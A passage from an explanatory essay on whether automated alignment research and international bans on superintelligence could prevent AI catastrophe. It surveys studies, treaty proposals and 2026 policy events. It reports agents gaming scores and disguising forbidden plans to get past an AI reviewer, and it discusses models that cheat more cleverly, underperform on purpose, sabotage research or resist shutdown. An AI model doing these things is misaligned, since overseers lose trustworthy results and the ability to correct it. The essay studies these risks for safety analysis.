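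For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

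Chen and colleagues do not claim that the comparison is fair. The humans submitted their ideas once and could not revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than those who took part. But an hour of an agent's work costs about $4, while the human participants earned $150 an hour, so the same money buys many more attempts from agents.

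Another experiment comes closer to the actual plan, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus scored 65 percent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, while the version that Anthropic released scored 72. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. In this experiment, however, Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test. The two models were also nearly equal in ability, so the result is only weak evidence about aligning a model far smarter than the one doing the research.

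Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

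They list other limits too. The tests are only a rough guide to what a model does in real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. The title on Anthropic's blog was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later version has a more modest title that drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

### Two open questions

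Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data unlike its training data, which resembles the problem of getting an agent to know when to ask for help. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

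The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But both rejected the finished papers, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims, but neither went back to look for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made many of the same mistakes when it tried one of the two questions.

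Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders also say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, the same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, so the tasks probably explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents could try something every half hour and see whether a number went up, while this study's agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

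### Which research people can check

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, offers an explanation. He sorts research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improved | Making a model deceive less often on a test |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out whether punishing a model's bad thoughts removes them or hides them |
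| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding what evidence would show that a superintelligence is safe |

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the first two kinds, because people have a good record of telling good science from bad. He is more worried about the third, where disagreements can last for generations, as they do in philosophy. Chen and colleagues tested agents on the first kind, and people chose the failures and the tests in advance. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts designing such tests as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of an experiment.

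The failure that kills everyone may be one that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues say that some failures are new, and that others were too rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test. A model that does something disastrous once in a million conversations would pass a test of 1,000 conversations 99.9 percent of the time. Other failures may appear only over days of work. An agent can run a half-hour experiment 336 times in a week, but a week-long experiment only once, so progress on these failures could fall behind progress in making AI more capable.

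A model's score can also improve while the fault remains. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Chen and colleagues' unseen tests make hidden faults less likely for the failures they studied, but can't rule them out in a model that can recognize a test. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thinks most present models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If he is right, success with today's models is weak evidence about the future models that matter most.

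### Whether checking is easier than finding

A common reply is that people don't have to do the research themselves, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. For example, Lean's small program can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have accepted no drafts.

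Even if checking solutions is easier than finding them, it may not be easy enough. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 solutions to an alignment problem, and 10 of them are sound. A reviewer accepts all 10 and catches 95 percent of the other 990. About 50 flawed solutions still get through, so five out of six accepted solutions are flawed. A second reviewer who is just as good and makes unrelated mistakes would cut the 50 to two or three, so about four out of five accepted solutions would be sound. If the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first, all 50 remain.

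In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect blind spots of this kind. They distinguish three ways the plan could fail. The AI could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. They study the third, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so people run the next system wrongly believing it is safe.

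AISI gives four reasons why such errors could be worse in research by AI than in research by people. Training an AI to satisfy reviewers leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Its mistakes may not look like human ones, and its arguments may be too hard for people to judge. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, also tend to make the same mistakes. Even if every result is correct, people may combine the results into an overconfident assessment.

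Human experts don't provide a firm standard either, since they disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Carlsmith points out that people usually trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right, and they don't yet know this about an AI. He also thinks the stakes differ from those in capabilities research. If bad capabilities research ruins a training run, the company can try again, but a mistake in the argument that a system is safe may not be discovered until the first critical try.

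### Using easy research to make hard research checkable

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve people's ability to check the rest. For example, researchers could test whether AI assistance lets physicists who know little string theory reproduce recent results that the AI has never seen. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of assistance help readers find them. Or they could train an AI on problems of one difficulty, test it on harder ones, and use the result to predict how it will do on still harder problems, where nobody can check the answers.

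These experiments are practical, and automated researchers could run an enormous number of them. But the last prediction is always about problems that people can't check, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this method doesn't work on an AI that deliberately misleads its testers.

If this approach works, the gains can build on each other. Suppose it takes ten generations to get from today's AI to superintelligence, and each has a five percent chance of containing a fatal error that nobody notices. The chance of getting through all ten is about 60 percent. If each generation's research instead halves the chance of error in the next, it is about 90 percent. Steady improvements could therefore be enough without one brilliant discovery, provided that checking improves faster than the systems become harder to check. If checking falls behind, the risk of missing a fatal error grows with each generation.

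### Whether a capable enough researcher is already dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to this plan as to weak pivotal acts, that an AI able to do the job would already be dangerous. Carlsmith discusses a similar view, that any AI doing science as well as the best humans would secretly be working against humans. One argument for this view is that such science requires long-term goals and an understanding of one's own situation. Another is that such an AI would start to ask what it really wants, and find that people are an obstacle to it.

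Carlsmith replies that alignment research as a whole has a long-term goal, but an AI contributing to it may need only a short task and no goal beyond that. He also expects that any AI able to take control from people could do alignment research as well as the best humans. (A rogue AI would eventually have to solve the same problem for its own successors.) Somebody would therefore probably have an AI capable enough to do the research for at least a while before losing control.

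This is a good reason to think the ability comes before the catastrophe, but it doesn't show that people could use it safely in between. An AI with bad aims might do poor work on purpose, and reviewers who see only what it submits can't tell how much better it could have done. The two studies don't settle the matter either. Chen and colleagues' agents were useful without being able to kill anyone, but they worked on problems where results could be scored. The agents given open questions failed at them, so nobody has yet seen how an AI behaves once it can do the research Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

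Carlsmith has another argument that holds even if he is wrong about this. Building a safe AI researcher is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build the superintelligence by themselves should think they could build the researcher too. This is a reason to prefer the plan to unaided human research, but not a reason to prefer it to building no superintelligence at all.

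### Whether automated research would protect people from other AI

The AI systems that do research in 2026 avoid causing ruin only because they are passively safe. The plan to automate alignment research doesn't guarantee that their successors will be safe. Each new system would be only as safe as the research behind it and the people or machines that checked that research. Quantilizers and agents that ask for help have guarantees that are proved under stated assumptions. Automating alignment research is a way to look for such a guarantee, and it might not produce one.

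Automated alignment research could reduce the danger from other people's AI more than most limited proposals could, because research results are easy to copy. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and almost any developer could use a method that needs half an hour of training or 2,400 examples. In the earlier example of six projects, sharing results that halved the other projects' risk raised the chance of avoiding ruin from 33 to 59 percent. Carlsmith adds that even if automated research never solved the problem, it could produce evidence of danger, which might persuade governments and companies to slow down.

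But a developer who doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to use a safety method that has any drawback, and the same agents can do research that makes AI more capable. Success in that research is often easy to measure, so automation may speed it up more than it speeds up alignment research. Carlsmith therefore says that people would still have to hold back the development of more capable AI while the automated researchers worked, and give those researchers enough computing power and staff.

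## Banning superintelligence while keeping narrow AI

Carlsmith's plan requires people to hold back more capable AI while automated researchers work on safety. Other proposals make holding it back the main aim. Governments would forbid anyone from building a superintelligence but leave most other AI alone. Unlike quantilizers and guardrails, a ban applies directly to rival developers. But somebody has to define exactly what the ban forbids, and governments that distrust each other have to comply with it.

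### An off switch and a halt

MIRI worked on the technical problem of alignment for most of its history, but in 2023 it began to turn towards policy and public argument. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate the dangers of each. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

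| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Off switch and halt:* countries build the means to stop AI development, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| *US national project:* the American government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| *Light touch:* companies carry on much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
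| *Threat of sabotage:* countries slow each other down by threatening attacks on AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An *off switch* is the set of laws, institutions and technical tools that would let the world stop dangerous AI development on demand. A *halt* is the decision to use it. Barnett and Scher think that people who disagree about a halt should be able to agree to build an off switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats. Building it would take years, so a government that waited until it was frightened might have no way to stop development.

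Barnett and Scher favour the first row, and their ratings are for a halt that works. A halt that several countries secretly ignored would not deserve a "low" for loss of control. They do list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the halt as a treaty led by the United States and China. They would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new system's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

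| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models were over the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the limit allows. People could keep using these models but could not heavily retrain them. A technical body could make exceptions, even above the upper limit, for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that it considered safe.

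To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days they would find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and bring it into a facility that inspectors can visit. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one.

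New chips are easier to track than old ones because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. To check what registered chips were doing, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the work the owner had declared. If they still could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Hidden old chips are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. At the speed they assume for the smaller cluster, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the treaty's upper limit in 12 days. This would break the treaty but probably not endanger anyone by itself, since people have already trained many models of that size. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years,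 which gives informants and inspectors time to find them.

Members would put pressure on countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty, first with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt the country's AI projects. Disrupting the projects of a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters hope to avoid. Yet a treaty without such enforcement would be weak, because a halt has to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

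### Where other proposals draw the line

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid superintelligence for twenty years, along with some steps towards it, including AI systems that improve other AI and systems able to break out of the computers that hold them. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, describes the target as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody can control. He would allow AI for defence, science and business.

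Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, draws the line differently in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, but allow those that are strong in only one or two of these ways. For example, he would allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, because the program can do nothing else and takes no action of its own.

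Aguirre's institute also organized the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They want to prohibit AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Under that definition, a system could surpass everyone at strategy, hacking and biology but escape the ban because it was mediocre at enough other things. MIRI's treaty closes this gap by counting any AI as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for this, so the treaty assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

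A definition of superintelligence can also be too broad. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law against superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary of the bill in which superintelligence includes any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or easily modified to do so. A court might find that some products already on sale fit this description.

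Aguirre's three properties are a better guide to what makes an AI dangerous, but a user can easily add autonomy to a permitted system, as Bengio and colleagues concede about Scientist AI. A regulator would therefore have to control what people did with the system after its release.

Another approach is to ban particular behaviours. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports on a declaration that would prohibit systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off. Testers can look for these behaviours in today's systems, though a system that recognizes the test might hide them.

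### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

Inspectors can measure computing power, which is an advantage of limiting it. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computing today.

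| Years after the treaty | Computing needed today to match a run at the upper limit | Chips that can do the work of 16 H100s today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |

After three years, governments would have to register single chips to stay equally strict, and eventually they would have to register home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The 1,000 hidden chips would also become more dangerous, because a result that takes them more than three years today would take about six weeks.

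Progress can also come suddenly. The *transformer*, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh. Another invention like it could weaken the treaty with little warning. The technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. If this slowed progress to 20 percent a year, the 27-fold improvement would take about 18 years instead of three. They think governments could enforce the restriction because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could interview many of them, and governments could protect those who reported violations.

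Counting skilled people made more sense in 2025 than it does now. Agents like those Chen and colleagues tested can do some of this work, and the treaty would let people keep running existing models. Such agents should be well suited to finding cheaper ways to train an AI, since a computer can score the results. Scher and colleagues warned that once people had built an AI able to automate much of this research, limits on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Scher's team thought their treaty would work if governments adopted it in 2025 but that later advances could make it less effective, and the advances of 2026 are a reason to doubt that the same text would still be enough.

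### Whether a narrow system could still kill people

An AI that designs viruses could help somebody kill billions of people even if it could do nothing else. It would not plan the attack, so it would not be a superintelligence under MIRI's definition, and it would lack the generality that Aguirre looks for. The limit on computing might cover it, but a developer could present it as medical research and ask for an exception.

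General systems well short of superintelligence can also do great damage. Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes the head of the American National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Even an immediate ban would not remove models already in use, and nobody can recall those released for public download.

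Scher and colleagues argue that humanity can probably survive misuse of AI, but that a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction. They may be right about extinction, but a plague that killed 99 percent of people would still defeat the aim of notkilleveryoneism. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent the three of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories in which people intend to kill.

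A halt would still help, since it would stop AI from making such attacks steadily easier. But governments would also need separate controls on dangerous biological models and on the laboratory materials an attacker needs. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, but only prohibiting that use is unlikely to deter someone who wants everyone dead.

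### Whether warning governments makes things worse

Landau-Taylor objects to the political strategy behind a ban. To get a treaty, campaigners have to convince governments that AI could become more powerful than any army. He expects governments that believe this to start military programmes of their own. Something similar happened in 1939, when physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and their warning helped to start the American programme that built one.

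Barnett and Scher include this danger as one of their four scenarios, the US national project. Some of what happened in 2026 also supports Landau-Taylor. According to Persuasion's essay, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models after Mythos's capabilities became clear. It later used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a weaker version, which forced Anthropic to disable both. This showed that the government could get a company to switch off a leading model, but it used that power to keep the model from foreigners.

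Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, replies that countries in an arms race could lose control of their own military systems, which no nation wants. Unlike a bomb, a misaligned superintelligence would turn against the government that built it. If leaders understood this, they would have a selfish reason to stop. Campaigners therefore have to persuade governments that nobody can control the technology, not only that it is powerful.

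Leaders may hear only that superintelligence is powerful. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump said that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams reports that he seemed unaware that the word had a specific meaning. He had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an order of 29 September gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. If the term comes to mean AI in general, it will be harder to explain that a ban on superintelligence would still allow most AI.

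Landau-Taylor's objection is a good reason to be careful about the message, but a weaker reason to stay silent. Companies already advertise how powerful their systems will be, so governments would learn about that power without any campaign. Nobody can tell how many military programmes exist because of warnings about extinction and how many would exist anyway.

Supporters of a treaty also point to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, but in 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. The world has survived those four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. Arms control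 shows that rivals can accept limits and inspections, but not that they can stop everyone.

Another objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers. Officials would track computers and researchers, and two countries would control which large models anyone could train. Scher and colleagues admit that this could help an authoritarian government. They answer that the present race is worse, since it could leave one to ten people controlling an obedient superintelligence. The comparison favours the treaty only if an obedient superintelligence is possible, and MIRI doubts that anyone could build one soon. Someone who shares that doubt has to defend the new powers mainly as protection against extinction, and should insist on narrow laws and public records to keep those powers from growing.

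### What a long delay would cost

MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades. At the earlier rate of a million deaths for each year of delay, a thirty-year halt would result in 30 million deaths, or 0.375 percent of eight billion people. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38 percent could support the halt only if it removed nearly all of the risk, while someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent could support it if it removed at least about four percent of the risk.

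If the exceptions for narrow AI allowed medical AI to provide half of the lost benefit, the number of lives lost would fall to 15 million. But an aligned superintelligence might do far more than speed up the present search for medicines. If it would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year, a thirty-year halt would result in 600 million more deaths, and even Hubinger could support it only if it removed three quarters of the risk.

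These figures count only deaths. Scher and colleagues say that the treaty would also hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. They add that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. If the early years of a halt achieve most of the reduction, the later ones could cause more deaths than they prevent. Governments should therefore be able to end the halt when the evidence allows. The treaty allows this, and its suggested conditions include several years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the next systems.

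### Slowing down is not the same as stopping

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Miotti answered that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". On 24 September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders for pacing and coordination but said that the situation's urgency required practical solutions.

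Miotti's claim is too strong. In the earlier example of ten generations of AI, each with a five percent chance of a fatal error, people have about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. If each generation takes twice as long, that chance stays the same and any disaster comes later. But if safety researchers use the extra time to halve the risk from each generation, the chance rises to 78 percent. Slowing down can therefore save lives, but only if people use the time to reduce the risk, and it doesn't set a point at which AI development must stop.

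A ban also need not be permanent. The October 2025 statement asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, a prohibition shifts the burden of proof. A company pacing itself may build the next system unless somebody shows that it is too dangerous, but under a prohibition it must wait until somebody shows that it is safe.

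### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Both kinds of proposal reached lawmakers that autumn. Miotti says that Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence in the British Parliament on 8 September. Sanders and Casar presented theirs on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill included penalties of up to 20 years in prison, had support from several employees of AI companies, and was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Republicans suffered setbacks in the November elections, but Trump can still veto a bill.

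His government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and were to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

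These measures could catch behaviour like the July attack on Hugging Face. But the accord is not a law. It doesn't slow development or forbid any kind of system, so a company could follow every part of it and still build a superintelligence.

The United States and China have also begun to talk. In September they agreed to discuss AI risks regularly and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions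 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

This is much less than MIRI's treaty requires. A rule that a human must approve each attack assumes that both armies will keep using AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, who thought the modest September results might be close to the most the two countries could manage. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the American government restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. Still, a channel for reporting incidents could be a beginning, since MIRI's own plan has an early stage in which countries build trust and share information before they accept limits.

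### Whether a ban would protect people

A ban does not make the permitted systems safe. Existing models and small new ones would avoid causing ruin only as long as they stayed passively safe. The limit on computing is a guess about where passive safety ends, so Scher and colleagues set it low. They do not claim to know that a model just below the limit would be harmless, particularly after several years of better algorithms or in the hands of someone who wants to kill.

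A ban could do more than any other limited proposal to reduce the danger from other people's systems. If every country enforced it, nobody would reach the first critical try until people had decided they were ready. In the six-project example, a ban that missed one dangerous project would leave a 20 percent chance of ruin, far less than with no ban. A partial ban would therefore still save many lives in expectation, unless it mainly stopped careful developers and left reckless ones running.

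To make the protection last, people would need to add limits that tighten as algorithms improve, controls on AI agents that do research, and separate defences against biological attacks. They would also have to use the time to learn how to build a superintelligence safely, or agree never to build one. At the end of 2026 no government had adopted such a ban, and the government of the country with the most advanced AI companies had promised to encourage superintelligence.
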